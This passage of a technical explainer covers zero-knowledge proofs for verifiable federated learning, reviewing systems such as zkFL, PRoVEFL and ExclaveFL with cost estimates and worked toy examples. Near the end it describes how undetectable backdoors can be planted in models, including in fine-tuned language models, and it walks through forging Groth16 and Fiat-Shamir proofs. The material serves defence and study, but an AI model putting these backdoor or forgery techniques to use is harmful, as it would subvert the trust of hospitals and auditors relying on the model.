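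zkLLMPoT, which Liang and colleagues published in October 2026 for language models, removes one of these loopholes. The auditor first sets the measure, such as the average loss on the next word. The trainer commits to its model before the auditor chooses the test texts, so it cannot have deliberately trained on them. The trainer then proves the model's loss on those texts. The proof contains no training step or training data, even though the name stands for a proof of training.

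For models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and texts of 512 tokens, Liang and colleagues report 41 to 59 seconds of proving, less than half a second of checking, and proofs of 17 to 20 MB. For 13 billion parameters, proving takes 131 seconds. They timed the main operations separately on artificial numbers and added up the times, so a complete proof may take longer. Committing to the weights takes another 138 to 206 seconds for the smaller models. A company does this once for each model it releases, but a federated client has a new local model in every round, so it would have to commit again each time unless it trains only a small part of the weights.

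The same protocol can show that a model has improved on an earlier one, such as the last global model. This check would catch a client that returns the global model unchanged, but it could also reject honest clients. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment in which further training on biomedical text lowered the loss on such text from 1.32 to 0.99 but raised the loss on the original kind of text from 1.19 to 1.63. A hospital that trained honestly on its own records could fail an auditor's general test in the same way, even though federated learning exists largely to learn from data that the other parties do not have.

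## The aggregator proving that it combined the updates correctly

A client that receives a new global model knows only its own update among the inputs. To check the aggregator's work, the client needs commitments to all the other updates. It also needs to know that the list of updates is complete, which a proof about the arithmetic cannot establish.

### A shared record of each round

Suppose the three hospitals commit to their honest updates as C₁, C₂ and C₃, and the correct average is (2, 1). The aggregator can leave out C₁ and prove that it correctly averaged the other two updates to get (2.5, 0.5). Hospital 1 would notice the omission, but hospitals 2 and 3 don't know that C₁ exists. To hide the omission from hospital 1, the aggregator can show it a second proof, with all three commitments and the average (2, 1). Each hospital then finds its own commitment in the statement it sees. If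 hospital 1 is offline, the aggregator can reuse that hospital's signed commitment from the previous round.

A shared record that nobody can edit afterwards exposes all three tricks. Rizzini and colleagues describe a record with one setup entry and one entry per round. The setup entry fixes the training rules, the aggregation rule and the starting model. Each round's entry contains a round identifier, the clients' commitments, the list of admitted clients, the result and a commitment to the new model.

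To stop the aggregator from leaving out updates, clients post their commitments to the record themselves. Lesaignoux and colleagues add a deadline, and the round's inputs are all the commitments with a valid signature posted by then. The verifier builds the statement from the record instead of accepting the aggregator's version. A proof that covers only C₂ and C₃ then fails, because the verifier checks it against all three commitments.

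Equivocation fails because every client compares the model it downloads with the same recorded commitment. Clients sign the round identifier along with their commitment to prevent replay. Ordinary signatures reveal who took part in each round, so Lesaignoux and colleagues suggest group signatures, which show only that some member of the group signed. The version they suggest also reveals when one member signs twice in the same round.

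Nobody can tell from the record whether a hospital is real or the aggregator invented it. Rizzini and colleagues found that none of their 13 systems fully solves this problem.

### zkFL, step by step

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *zkFL*, use a general-purpose proof system for the plain sum of the updates. A round works like this:

1. Each client trains and makes a separate Pedersen commitment to every entry of its update. It signs the commitments and sends them to the aggregator, together with the update and the random numbers behind the commitments.
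2. The aggregator adds up the updates. It also adds up the commitments, which gives commitments to the total.
3. The aggregator makes a proof with Halo2, a system that the cryptocurrency Zcash uses. The statement contains all the clients' commitments and signatures and the commitments to the total. The circuit checks that the commitments match the updates, that the total is their sum, and that the signatures are valid.
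4. The clients receive the total, its commitments and the proof, and check the proof before they start the next round.

In a second version, the computers that maintain a blockchain check the proof and record a hash of the total's commitments, and clients only look up the hash. They have to wait until the record is final, which takes about 15 minutes on Ethereum and an hour on Bitcoin.

Rizzini and colleagues' survey gives costs for ResNet-50, an image network with 23.5 million parameters. The original paper supports some of these figures better than others:

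| | In the survey | In the zkFL paper |
|---|---|---|
| Clients | 32 | Tests with 1 to 32, but no number given for the proof timings |
| Proving | 55 minutes | 54.72 minutes, measured |
| Checking | 27 minutes | About half the proving time |
| Proof size | 628 KB | The same, but estimated |
| Extra upload per client | 491 MB | Estimated, as about 982 MB in the text and 497 MB in a table |

The estimates are doubtful. At 32 bytes each, 23.5 million commitments take 753 MB, which matches none of the three upload figures. The paper's proof sizes for all nine networks are proportional to the number of parameters, but a single Halo2 proof grows only with the logarithm of the circuit size, so the real proof could be much smaller than 628 KB.

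The measured proving time also seems too short for the circuit. With 32 clients, the circuit has to recompute 753 million commitments, which leaves 4.4 microseconds for each. Nova needed about 1 microsecond per constraint on 16 processor cores, and a commitment takes several hundred constraints even on a curve designed for circuits. Even a single client would leave only 140 microseconds per commitment, which still seems too little. The timing therefore probably covers a smaller circuit than the one the paper describes.

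### Why such a short proof takes so long to check

One reason is the proof system, Zcash's version of Halo2, which proves the values of polynomials by repeated halving, as Bulletproofs do. This keeps the proof short and avoids a trusted setup, but the verifier's work grows in proportion to the size of the circuit.

The other reason is the size of the statement. With 32 clients, it contains 753 million commitments, or 24 GB, and any verifier has to read them all. A proof system with faster verification would not change this. Wang and colleagues leave the 24 GB out of their communication estimate, which counts only a client's own update and commitments plus the proof. Their comparison of blockchain fees includes the 20,000 gas for storing one hash but not the work of checking the proof.

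A plain sum doesn't need a circuit, because clients can add up the Pedersen commitments themselves, as with the hospitals' total in the first section. The aggregator then only has to open the combined commitment to the announced total. The signatures are public too, so clients can verify them directly.

If each client made one commitment to its whole update, as in ACORN, the 24 GB would shrink to 1 kB. The verifier would still need one group multiplication per parameter to check the total.

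### Other proofs of an average

zkFDL makes the statement smaller by using hashes. Rizzini and colleagues describe how the aggregator hashes each update with MiMC7, a hash function designed for circuits, and makes a Groth16 proof that the hashes match the updates and that the result is their sum. Each client also sends its own hash to a smart contract, which checks that the hashes add up to the total that the aggregator stated.

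Comparing only totals is risky because many lists of hashes have the same total. With many clients, finding fake updates whose hashes add up to a given total is far easier than finding one fake update with a given hash. Each client should also check that its own hash is in the statement, which zkFDL allows.

VerifBFL uses Nova for two proofs. Each client trains, adds noise for privacy, and proves its model's accuracy on a test set. Each step of this proof runs the model on one test example and adds 1 to a counter if the answer is right. The client uploads its model to a file-sharing network and posts the file's address and the proof to a blockchain. The aggregator downloads the models and proves that it computed their weighted average. The aggregator sees every noisy model, and the accuracy proof has the weaknesses described in the previous section.

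The measurements in Rizzini and colleagues' survey cover very different tasks:

| System | Task | Clients | Proving the aggregation | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkFL | ResNet-50 | 32, according to the survey | 55 min | 27 min |
| zkFDL | Small network for recognising activities | 10 or 20 | Not reported | 1.4 or 1.8 million gas |
| VerifBFL | Small digit network | 5 | 2.2 s | 0.54 s |
| VPFL | Small digit network | 100 | 1.3 s | 0.7 s |

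VerifBFL also needs a one-off setup of 106 seconds for the aggregation proof and 786 seconds for the accuracy proof. After setup, the accuracy proof takes each client 82 seconds per round. VPFL adds up Pedersen commitments instead of using a general circuit, and uses Bulletproofs to show that the result is within range. It handled 20 times as many clients as VerifBFL in less time, though on a newer computer.

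zkFL-Health, which Sharma and colleagues propose for hospitals, is a design without such measurements. It would run the aggregator inside trusted hardware, so that the server's operator can't read the updates, and add a proof that the aggregator used exactly the committed updates.

*martFL* (2023) is for a marketplace where a buyer pays sellers for updates. The buyer commits to a weight for each seller, which determines that seller's payment, and proves that it averaged the updates with those weights. The proof doesn't show that the buyer chose the weights fairly. Similarly, an aggregator that filters out suspicious updates could exclude honest clients and still prove that it averaged the rest correctly.

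### Why medians and Krum are costly to prove

To close this gap, the aggregator has to prove the filtering as well. It can't reveal the updates, and its proof must have the same form whichever updates it rejects. The work for a simple circuit with 1,000 clients and a million parameters is roughly as follows:

| Rule | Multiplications of secret values | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Average | None | None |
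| Median of each parameter | 2 billion | 1 billion |
| Krum | 500 billion | 1 million |
| Similarity of each update to the sum (filtering only) | 1 billion | 2,000 |

The median needs a sorted list for every parameter, and each comparison takes dozens of constraints.

Krum needs few comparisons but many multiplications. As Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) define it in *PRoVEFL*, Krum computes the squared distance between every pair of updates. If at most f of the n clients are malicious, each update's score is the sum of its n − f − 2 smallest distances, and the update with the lowest score becomes the result. With 1,000 clients and a million parameters per update, there are 499,500 distances, each a sum of a million squares.

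### A filter designed to be proved

Lesaignoux and colleagues use the last rule in the table and measure how well two directions match by their *cosine similarity*

cos(x, y) = ⟨x, y⟩ / (‖x‖·‖y‖)

where ⟨x, y⟩ is the inner product and ‖x‖ is the norm. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Clients below a threshold T are out.

Each client scales its update to length 1, publishes commitments to the original norm and to every entry of the scaled update uᵢ, and gives the aggregator the committed values. Anyone can add the clients' commitments entry by entry to get commitments to s, the sum of the scaled updates. The aggregator then has to prove which clients satisfy cos(s, uᵢ) ≥ T.

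The formula contains a division and square roots, which are awkward to prove. Because uᵢ has length 1, the aggregator can multiply both sides by ‖s‖ and square them, which gives two simpler conditions:

⟨s, uᵢ⟩² − T²·‖s‖² ≥ 0 and ⟨s, uᵢ⟩ ≥ 0

The second condition is necessary because squaring removes the sign. Without it, an update that points in exactly the wrong direction would pass.

The inner products are easy to prove because multiplying a commitment to one number by a second number gives a commitment to their product. The aggregator multiplies the commitments to the entries of uᵢ by the entries of s and adds up the results. It uses a Sigma protocol to show that it multiplied by the correct entries of s, without revealing them.

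Suppose hospital 3 again submits (−1, 4) instead of (2, 1), and the threshold is 0.9. The scaled updates add up to s = (1.20, 1.86), and ‖s‖² is 4.93. Each squared inner product must be at least 0.9² × 4.93 = 3.99.

| Hospital | Update | Scaled to length 1 | Inner product with s | Squared | Included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2) | (0.45, 0.89) | 2.21 | 4.87 | Yes |
| 2 | (3, 0) | (1, 0) | 1.20 | 1.45 | No |
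| 3 | (−1, 4) | (−0.24, 0.97) | 1.52 | 2.30 | No |

The filter rejects the dishonest update, but it also rejects the update from honest hospital 2, which is even further from the sum. Only hospital 1's update remains, so the result is (1, 2), as hospital 3 wanted. The aggregator can still prove that it followed the rule. A single client has much less influence on the sum in a larger group, but a proof of robust aggregation can't make up for a poor rule.

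### Hiding who was rejected

Lesaignoux and colleagues keep the decisions secret, even from the clients concerned, because an attacker who learned that its update had failed could adjust it until it barely passed. The aggregator commits to a bit for each client, 1 for included and 0 for excluded. It then proves that one of three cases holds: the bit is 1 and both conditions hold, the bit is 0 and the first condition fails, or the bit is 0 and the second fails.

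To hide which case is true, the aggregator fakes the proofs for the two false cases. In a Schnorr proof that somebody knows a k such that D = k·H, anyone who can choose the challenge c in advance can fake the messages by picking z at random and setting A = z·H − c·D. Here the three challenges must add up to a hash of the first messages. The aggregator can choose only two of them freely, so at least one proof must be genuine.

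The final step is a weighted sum. The aggregator multiplies each client's scaled update by its original norm and by the hidden bit, so excluded updates contribute nothing. The number of included clients, m, also stays hidden, but adding the commitments to the bits gives a commitment to m. For each parameter with sum S, the aggregator proves that the announced average z is S/m rounded to the nearest whole number by showing that 2·(m·z − S) lies between −m and m. For S = 7, m = 3 and z = 2, this gives −2, which lies between −3 and 3.

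Restoring the original norms creates a weakness, because the cosine ignores length. An update with a cosine of 0.9 can have 44% of its length at right angles to the sum. If a client makes such an update 30 times longer, the filter still accepts it, and the part at right angles is 13 times as long as an ordinary update. The protocol keeps all values within public ranges to prevent wrap-around, but that doesn't necessarily limit the norm enough, so a federation would also need a norm bound.

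An optional version gives each included client a weight of 1/(1 − cosine), so a client with a cosine of 0.99 counts ten times as much as one with 0.9. This reduces the influence of borderline updates, but it also gives more weight to an attacker who can predict the direction of the sum.

### Accuracy and running time

Lesaignoux and colleagues tested the basic filter on handwriting, tweets and artificial data, with at least 20 clients, of which 10% to 40% were malicious. They used six attacks and compared the final accuracy with that of plain averaging without an attack:

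| Method | Average loss of accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| FLAegis, the filter they started from | 1.8 |
| Their provable version | 2.7 |
| Median | 2.8 |
| Krum, given the true number of attackers | 4.1 |
| Lomar | 10.4 |
| M3D-FL | 19.5 |
| SafeFL | 21.9 |

Making the filter provable therefore lowered accuracy by 0.9 points. The provable version is about as accurate as the median, since the difference of 0.1 points is well within the variation between tests. Its clearest weakness was against the STATOPT attack on the tweets, where its accuracy fell to about 75% with 40% malicious clients, while the median, Krum and FLAegis stayed near 79%.

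The tests covered attacks that make the whole model worse. They did not include a backdoor, which leaves overall accuracy almost unchanged, or an attacker who designs updates to pass this filter.

The running times for large models are estimates. Lesaignoux and colleagues counted the operations and used published speeds for a large cloud server. The last column adds the size of the clients' commitments at 32 bytes each:

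| Parameters | Clients | Proving | Checking | Commitments to read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 | 108 s | 9 s | 320 MB |
| 1 million | 100 | 147 s | 86 s | 3.2 GB |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 359 s | 84 s | 3.2 GB |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 1,803 s | 842 s | 32 GB |

The 147 seconds in the second row looks too low, because by the paper's own operation counts, ten times as many parameters should take nearly ten times as long to prove. The paper also describes a Python prototype that made and checked proofs within minutes at the smaller sizes tested. Those proofs were hundreds of megabytes in size.

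These figures assume that the aggregator honestly checks that each scaled update has length 1. If it might collude with a client, every client has to prove that its own scaled update has this length. With a million parameters, that takes each client an estimated 156 seconds, and checking the proofs of 1,000 clients takes another 28 minutes.

The proofs are not succinct, because the parts for the inner products and the final sum grow in proportion to the number of clients times the number of parameters.

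### Several servers checking each other

In Lesaignoux and colleagues' protocol, the aggregator sees every update. PRoVEFL is designed to avoid this by using two or more servers, at least one of which must be honest. Each server handles a different part of the parameters. Clients encrypt their updates in a way that lets the servers compute on them without decrypting them, and decrypting a result requires all the servers.

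Comparing encrypted numbers is very slow, so the servers decrypt intermediate results disguised by a secret factor r. For Krum, they see each squared distance multiplied by r². Because r² is positive, the order of the distances stays the same, and the servers can sort them as ordinary numbers. The servers add small random amounts so that a client who knows its own update can't work out r.

Pairings let the servers check each other's calculations. The servers jointly publish K = r·G without any of them knowing r, and a client commits to an entry u as u·K. Suppose two clients' entries are 3 and 1, and r is 5. Their commitments are 15·G and 5·G, which differ by 10·G. Pairing this difference with itself gives 100·e(G, G), so the check passes only if the server responsible reported 5²·(3 − 1)² = 100. If a check fails, an honest server refuses to help with the decryption and the round stops.

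This method supports Krum, the trimmed mean (which drops the highest and lowest values of each parameter) and several other rules without a general circuit. However, Krum's computation still grows with the square of the number of clients, because the servers check every parameter for every pair of clients. With 100 clients and 100,000 parameters, this requires 495 million pairings. At 2 milliseconds each, they would take 11 days in sequence, though servers can run them in parallel.

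The commitments also seriously weaken privacy because, unlike Pedersen commitments, they contain no random number, and Kasyap and colleagues have the clients publish them to everyone. Anyone can compute 1·K, 2·K, 3·K and so on until one matches a published commitment, which takes at most 65,536 attempts for a 16-bit entry. Kasyap and colleagues rely on discrete logarithms being hard to find, but they are hard to find only when the hidden number could be anything in a huge range.

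The PRoVEFL paper reports that its system runs up to 100 times faster than Prio and up to 10 times faster than ELSA, a two-server system. Neither Prio nor ELSA proves that the servers aggregated correctly, so the comparison does not show how PRoVEFL would perform against a general-purpose proof.

### What a tailored proof gains over a general circuit

With 1,000 clients and a million parameters, the tailored proof for Lesaignoux and colleagues' filter takes an estimated 30 minutes to make. A general circuit for the same rule would need about 2 billion constraints for the multiplications and, using Poseidon, about 17 billion more to tie the updates to the clients' hashes. At Nova's rate of 1 microsecond per constraint, this would take more than five hours, not counting range checks. The tailored proof is faster mainly because it works directly on the commitments and avoids the hashing.

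The general circuit is better for the verifier, who would read 32 kB of hashes and a short proof instead of spending 14 minutes checking 32 GB of commitments. The tailored proof takes less work overall if a single auditor checks it, but if all 1,000 clients check it, they spend 234 hours in total, far more than the aggregator saves.

A general circuit also allows a wider choice of aggregation rules. At 32 constraints per comparison, a median would add about nine hours at Nova's rate, but it did not improve accuracy in the tests above. For Krum, the circuit can check the distances between updates instead of computing them, which avoids the 500 billion multiplications. The distances follow from the inner products of all pairs of updates, which form the matrix P = U·Uᵀ, where each row of U is an update. Once the aggregator has committed to U and P, the verifier picks a random vector x, and the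 circuit checks that U·(Uᵀ·x) = P·x. A wrong P passes with negligible probability, and the check takes about a billion multiplications, roughly as many as the cosine filter. The aggregator still has to compute all the distances, but it can do this outside the circuit with ordinary arithmetic, which graphics cards do quickly.

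## What the participants still have to trust

A hospital that accepts a proof that the average was computed correctly no longer has to trust the aggregator's arithmetic. It relies instead on the mathematical assumptions behind the proof, on whoever generated the public parameters, and on the people who wrote the circuit. It still has to trust the other hospitals' data, because a proof of training shows only what a client did with its data, not whether the data is accurate.

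### Why short proofs are only arguments

It is probably the case that the verifier would accept some short proofs of false statements, but that nobody can find one in a reasonable time. Cryptographers therefore call short proofs "arguments". A 192-byte proof has 1,536 bits, so there are 2¹⁵³⁶ possible proofs. If no false statement had an acceptable proof, someone with unlimited time could settle any statement by running the verifier on all of them. Trying every one-megabyte witness instead would take 2⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ attempts. Proofs this short would therefore give an enormous shortcut for problems that researchers believe have none.

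Better computers or attacks can make it possible to forge proofs in an argument system. An auditor who checks an old proof therefore needs to know that it existed before anyone could have forged it. A dated public record can show this.

Cryptographers usually justify a scheme with a *reduction*, a method for turning any successful attacker into a solver for a well-studied problem. They prefer problems where an efficient referee can check whether the solver has succeeded. For discrete logarithms, the referee sends k·G and checks whether the answer is k. The assumption that such a problem is hard is called *falsifiable*, and nearly all common assumptions are of this kind. *Separating Succinct Non-Interactive Arguments From All Falsifiable Assumptions* (Gentry and Wichs, 2010) showed that a reduction that can only run the attacker as a black box cannot prove a succinct non-interactive argument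 for general statements secure under any falsifiable assumption.

Roughly, they consider an attacker with unlimited computing power that outputs false statements with proofs that the verifier accepts. An efficient program can't distinguish these from true statements with honest proofs, because the proofs are too short to reveal the difference. The reduction would therefore work just as well with an ordinary program that outputs true statements and honest proofs. The reduction and this program together would solve the supposedly hard problem efficiently, so the assumption would be false.

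Designers of zk-SNARKs therefore rely on stronger assumptions. Some assume that anyone who produces certain group elements must know the number connecting them, an assumption no referee can test. Others treat a group or a hash function as ideal. The barrier doesn't show that any of these systems is insecure, and it doesn't apply to interactive protocols. Gentry and Wichs note that four messages are enough for succinct arguments under standard assumptions. A federation could use such a protocol if its clients stayed online to answer challenges, but the proof would convince only the aggregator.

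The result concerns attackers who choose the false statement after seeing the public parameters. A dishonest client can do this because its statement includes a commitment to its own update. Chen and Jin (2026), in *On the Impossibility of SNARGs with Short CRS*, studied the easier case in which the attacker must choose the statement before seeing the parameters. They found similar barriers when the public parameters are much shorter than the witness, though only for certain kinds of reduction and under further assumptions. One of their results covers incrementally verifiable computation, the technique for chaining training steps or rounds into one proof.

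### Who knows the setup secret

Groth16's verifier checks that A·B = α·β + P·γ + C·δ, where P comes from the public statement. Anyone who kept the secret numbers from the setup can forge a proof of a false statement without a witness. Suppose those secrets are α = 2, β = 3, γ = 5 and δ = 7, with all arithmetic modulo 97, and a false statement gives P = 4. The forger can pick A = 10 and B = 20, whose product is 200, or 6 modulo 97. The equation becomes 6 = 6 + 20 + 7·C, so C = 11 completes a proof that the verifier accepts.

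Nobody could recognise the forgery, because honest provers also send a random A and B and the C that fits them. For the same reason, a leaked secret doesn't expose the data behind existing proofs, which look just like proofs made without a witness. Parameters that were malformed from the start could still weaken privacy, so clients should check that the parameters are consistent before using them.

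To reduce the risk of a leak, the participants can generate the secret jointly in a *ceremony*. Suppose three hospitals want to publish s·G and s²·G without any of them knowing s:

1. Hospital 1 picks 2 and publishes 2·G and 4·G.
2. Hospital 2 picks 3, multiplies the first element by 3 and the second by 9, and publishes 6·G and 36·G.
3. Hospital 3 picks 4 and publishes 24·G and 576·G.

The secret s is 24, the product of the hospitals' factors, but each hospital knows only its own factor. Each also proves that it used the previous hospital's elements correctly. If at least one hospital deletes its factor, nobody can reconstruct s. With Plonk, a hospital that joins later can multiply its own factor into the parameters. Groth16 needs an additional ceremony for each circuit.

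A verifier is safe only if it trusts at least one participant in the ceremony. If the three hospitals run it alone, they can collude to deceive an outside auditor, so the auditor should contribute a factor too.

Who can run the setup also depends on who checks the proofs. When clients prove things only to the aggregator, the aggregator can run the setup alone, because the setup's secret could only help someone deceive the aggregator. This suits a federation of phones, where a joint setup with millions of clients is impractical. When the aggregator proves things to the clients, however, it must not know the secret for those proofs.

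Systems without a secret setup avoid these problems, but their proofs are longer or slower to verify. That is usually acceptable for a federation, unless it checks its proofs on a public ledger.

### Flaws in hashed challenges and spot checks

With the Fiat–Shamir method, a prover can cheat if the hash that produces the challenges leaves out part of the statement, because the prover can choose that part after computing the challenges. An aggregator could fake the hospitals' total from the first section this way. To check the announced total of 6, the verifier adds the three commitments, subtracts 6·G, and calls the result D. The aggregator must then show that D is a multiple of H by sending A and z such that z·H = A + c·D, where c is the challenge.

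Suppose the aggregator hashes only A to get the challenge c, and colludes with hospital 3, which hasn't committed yet. The aggregator sets A = 5·G and gets, say, c = 20. It then picks any z and solves the equation for D, getting (z·H − 5·G)/20. Modulo 97, −5/20 is 24, so D contains 24·G and the committed values add up to 30 instead of 6. Hospital 3 chooses the commitment that produces this D, and the check passes. Hashing all the commitments and the announced total along with A prevents the attack. Many modern proof systems have had this flaw.

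In 2025, researchers found an attack on the Fiat-Shamir method that works even when the prover hashes everything it should, but it requires a circuit designed for the attack. Schneier on Security's *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* calls the result exciting in theory but unlikely to lead to practical attacks, because the circumstances are highly contrived. The result still rules out a general security proof for the method. It also gives a federation one more reason not to accept a circuit that a single party wrote and nobody else examined.

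Hash-based proofs also had a setback in late 2025, which concerns their spot checks. The number of checks depends on a threshold δ. The test has to reject any table that differs from every polynomial of low degree in more than a fraction δ of its entries. One check misses such a table with probability of about 1 − δ. For tables twice as long as the polynomial requires, designers often assumed that δ could be close to 0.5, although mathematicians had proved the test secure only up to about 0.29. The number of checks needed for 100 bits of security is then roughly as follows:

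| Threshold δ | Chance that one check misses | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (conjectured) | 0.50 | 100 |
| 0.29 (proven) | 0.71 | 200 |

Crites and Stewart (2025), in *On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures*, disproved the conjectures that allowed the highest thresholds and proposed slightly weaker versions that may still be true. The disproved conjectures underlie FRI, the folding test in STARKs, and its successors DEEP-FRI, STIR and WHIR. Krachun, Kazanin and Haböck (2026), in *Failure of proximity gaps close to capacity*, found a simple counterexample for tables over prime fields.

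The practical effect is small. According to zkSecurity's *Proximity Gaps*, switching to proven thresholds roughly doubles the proof size and the verifier's time, while moving to the nearest thresholds that are still plausible adds at most 2–3%. The prover's time hardly changes in either case. A federation can use the proven thresholds, since a 200 kB proof that grows to 400 kB is still 1% of a 40 MB update.

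### Missing constraints and redundant ones

Sound cryptography doesn't help if the circuit accepts false witnesses. The training circuit in the second section, for instance, needed range checks to stop a client from claiming 0.3 as a prediction instead of 1. Attackers have exploited missing constraints in deployed systems to forge transactions. Such an attack is hard to notice because the verifier sees only a zero-knowledge proof, which hides the values that would reveal the forgery.

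A bug in a shared library can undermine many applications at once. *AI meets Cryptography 2* (Chaliasos and Pham, 2026) reports that an AI auditor found one in a library for OpenVM, the zkVM with the unchecked byte described earlier. The library checks equations between pairings using a value the prover supplies, but it didn't verify that this value belonged to the right set of numbers. A dishonest prover could therefore pass off any pairing equation as true. The bug was outside OpenVM's proving system and affected only programs that used the library.

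Verifying a Groth16 proof means checking a pairing equation, so the pairing bug in OpenVM's library could have caused an aggregator to accept invalid proofs when merging its clients' Groth16 proofs. The final proof would still have looked correct. People at the security firm zkSecurity confirmed the bug, and OpenVM's developers have fixed it.

Designers also have a reason to remove constraints, since each one adds to the prover's work. *Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits* describes how to do this safely. Compilers such as EZKL build each operation from a template that contains every check it might need, even if a neighbouring operation already makes some of them redundant. For example, a ReLU may check that its output is within a certain range when the next layer checks the same number against a tighter one.

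Removing such checks one by one can be dangerous. Take three constraints:

- x + y = 10
- x is between 0 and 10
- y is between 0 and 10

Either range check is redundant, because the other one and the sum imply it. With neither check, x = −5 and y = 15 would pass.

The paper's tool records which constraints each known fact depends on. It removes a check only if the remaining constraints still imply everything the check enforced, without circular reasoning. On circuits with up to 25.3 million constraints, it removed 25.5% of the constraints and cut proving time by 33.4% on average. The largest reductions were 48.7% in constraints and 72.8% in proving time. Existing optimisers removed at most 0.4% of the constraints.

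These tests cover only circuits for running a finished model, though training circuits contain similar range checks. The guarantee is only that every witness that passes the smaller circuit would also have passed the original, so any constraint missing from the original is still missing.

### Honest training on bad data

Rizzini and colleagues point out that a client can still poison the model by training correctly on bad data that it committed to in advance. Signatures from the source of the data can stop the client from inventing records. A hospital's scanner could sign each image, or a laboratory could sign one hash that covers all its records for the month, and the circuit would check the signature along with the training. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* makes a similar point about oracles, which are services that fetch data from websites. They can guarantee which website a weather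 report came from, but not that the report is accurate.

A hospital scanner can authenticate an image but not the diagnosis a doctor adds to it, and an attacker can create a backdoor with wrong diagnoses alone. A client can also skew the result by choosing which genuine records to include. In the one-weight model, a client that holds the examples with y = 3 and y = −1 but commits only to the second can prove a weight of 0.1. To prevent this, the laboratory's signature should cover the complete list of records, and the circuit should check that the client used all of them.

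A dishonest participant can do more damage by registering fake clients. Suppose one of three hospitals registers three invented ones. It then controls four of the six updates, and each can come with a valid proof of training on bad data. A robust aggregation rule would also fail, because the attacker has the majority. Rizzini and colleagues suggest verified identities, limits or deposits for participants, and agreements among the organisations involved. These measures are easier to apply to hospitals, which can check each other's licences, than to phones.

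### Backdoors that no test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor no efficient test can detect, as mentioned in the first section. In their example, a bank hires a company to train a loan-approval model, and the company wants to sell customers a way to get any loan approved by changing a few digits of their application.

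Their first construction works for any model and uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The company adds a component to the network that checks whether certain minor digits of the input form a valid signature of the rest. If they do, the component changes the output. Without the key, nobody who tests the model can find an input on which it differs from the original. However, someone who reads the weights might notice the component. A proof of training would also exclude it, because the declared program doesn't produce it.

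The second construction is harder to stop. It applies to networks with a fixed, random first layer, where training adjusts only the last layer. Each unit in the first layer computes the cosine of a random weighted sum of the inputs. The attacker draws weights that look random but share a hidden pattern, so adding one secret vector to any input shifts every sum by about half a period. This roughly negates each cosine, which flips the model's yes-or-no output.

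An attacker can plant a backdoor by running the prescribed training program on the prescribed data and changing only the random numbers. A proof of training that lets the trainer pick those numbers would not detect this. Finding the backdoor is as hard as certain problems about high-dimensional lattices, even with all the weights and the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues list three remedies: the verifier supplies the randomness, the trainer proves that it sampled correctly, or several servers generate the randomness together.

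In federated learning, the aggregator usually chooses the starting weights, so it could plant such a backdoor before the first round. The hospitals and the aggregator should therefore generate the seed for these weights jointly. Goldwasser and colleagues proved their result for only two kinds of simple network and left open whether it extends to other training methods.

The starting model needs the same scrutiny if it comes from outside the federation. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that the signature-based backdoor can survive further training by gradient descent. If a federation fine-tunes a supplier's language model, a backdoor from the supplier may remain even if every client proves that it performed every step correctly. Proofs for LoRA have this limit too, because they treat the frozen weights as given.

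Once a proof covers the program, the starting model and the randomness, an attacker can manipulate only the training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) showed that a backdoor planted purely through false labels can't be hidden as well as the ones above. The training procedure has to learn from the labels which inputs trigger the backdoor, so a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn this too.

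Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret key was a single position in the text, the attacker and the defender both succeeded as they got more examples. With a random key that made the rule cryptographically hard to learn, neither did better than chance.

This is only partly reassuring for a federation. A hospital that receives a new model usually has no labelled examples of triggers until after an attack. The theorem also assumes that the secret affects only the labels, and that the training inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs that later trigger the backdoor. A client that can invent its whole dataset can also design the inputs around a secret, which the theorem does not cover. Signed data would bring the client closer to the theorem's assumptions.

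### What the proofs hide, and from whom

A zero-knowledge proof hides the witness, which here includes the training data, from the people who read the proof but not from the computer that makes it. A phone or small hospital that lacks the hardware to make the proof and uses a cloud company instead would have to give that company its training data.

The proof also doesn't hide what the aggregator receives outside it, such as the plain updates in zkFL. Secure aggregation shows the aggregator only the sum, but even the sum can reveal a single update. The three hospitals' updates add up to (6, 3). If hospitals 2 and 3 share their updates, (3, 0) and (2, 1), they can subtract both from the sum to get hospital 1's update, (1, 2). A dishonest aggregator can do the same without a real accomplice by inventing every client except one, so fake identities threaten privacy as well as the model.

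An aggregator can also attack privacy by sending different models to different clients and comparing their responses. A shared record of the global model prevents this, but proofs of correct training don't, because each client trains correctly on the model it received.

The public statement can reveal information too. The counts mᵢ in the weighted average show how many patients each hospital has, and a proof that a model passes an accuracy threshold reveals something about the data behind it. The aggregator could keep the counts in the witness instead, but then the clients would have to prove them.

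Every participant receives the model, which can memorise parts of its training data. A proof that the hospitals trained and averaged correctly does not reduce this risk. Limiting it requires differential privacy, in which clients add noise. If they skip the noise, the published model may leak patient data even though secure aggregation hid every update.

### Trusted hardware instead of proofs

A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor that isolates a program from the rest of the computer and from the computer's owner. The processor can also sign a statement, called an *attestation*, that identifies the program. An ordinary attestation describes the program as it was when it started. If the hospital's environment then uses a secret key to send updates, an attacker who extracts that key from memory can send any update and make it appear genuine. Researchers have found many ways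 to extract secrets from such environments.

*ExclaveFL* (Guo, Paverd and colleagues, 2024) needs no secrets in the protected memory. It calls the protected programs *exclaves*. After each task, a separate security chip signs a record containing hashes of the program, its inputs and its outputs. The output of one task is the input of another, so their hashes have to match. For example, the hash of the model that the aggregator sends has to match the hash of the model that each client trains on. An auditor can check the whole chain of records and detect if somebody failed to add the noise, changed the data between rounds or left out a client's update.

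They trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, for ten rounds with four clients, each on one H100 graphics card:

| Task | Without protection | With exclaves | Extra time per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local training | 8,387 s | 8,659 s | 27 s |
| Adding noise for privacy | 1,035 s | 1,176 s | 14 s |
| Aggregation | 9 s | 50 s | 4 s |
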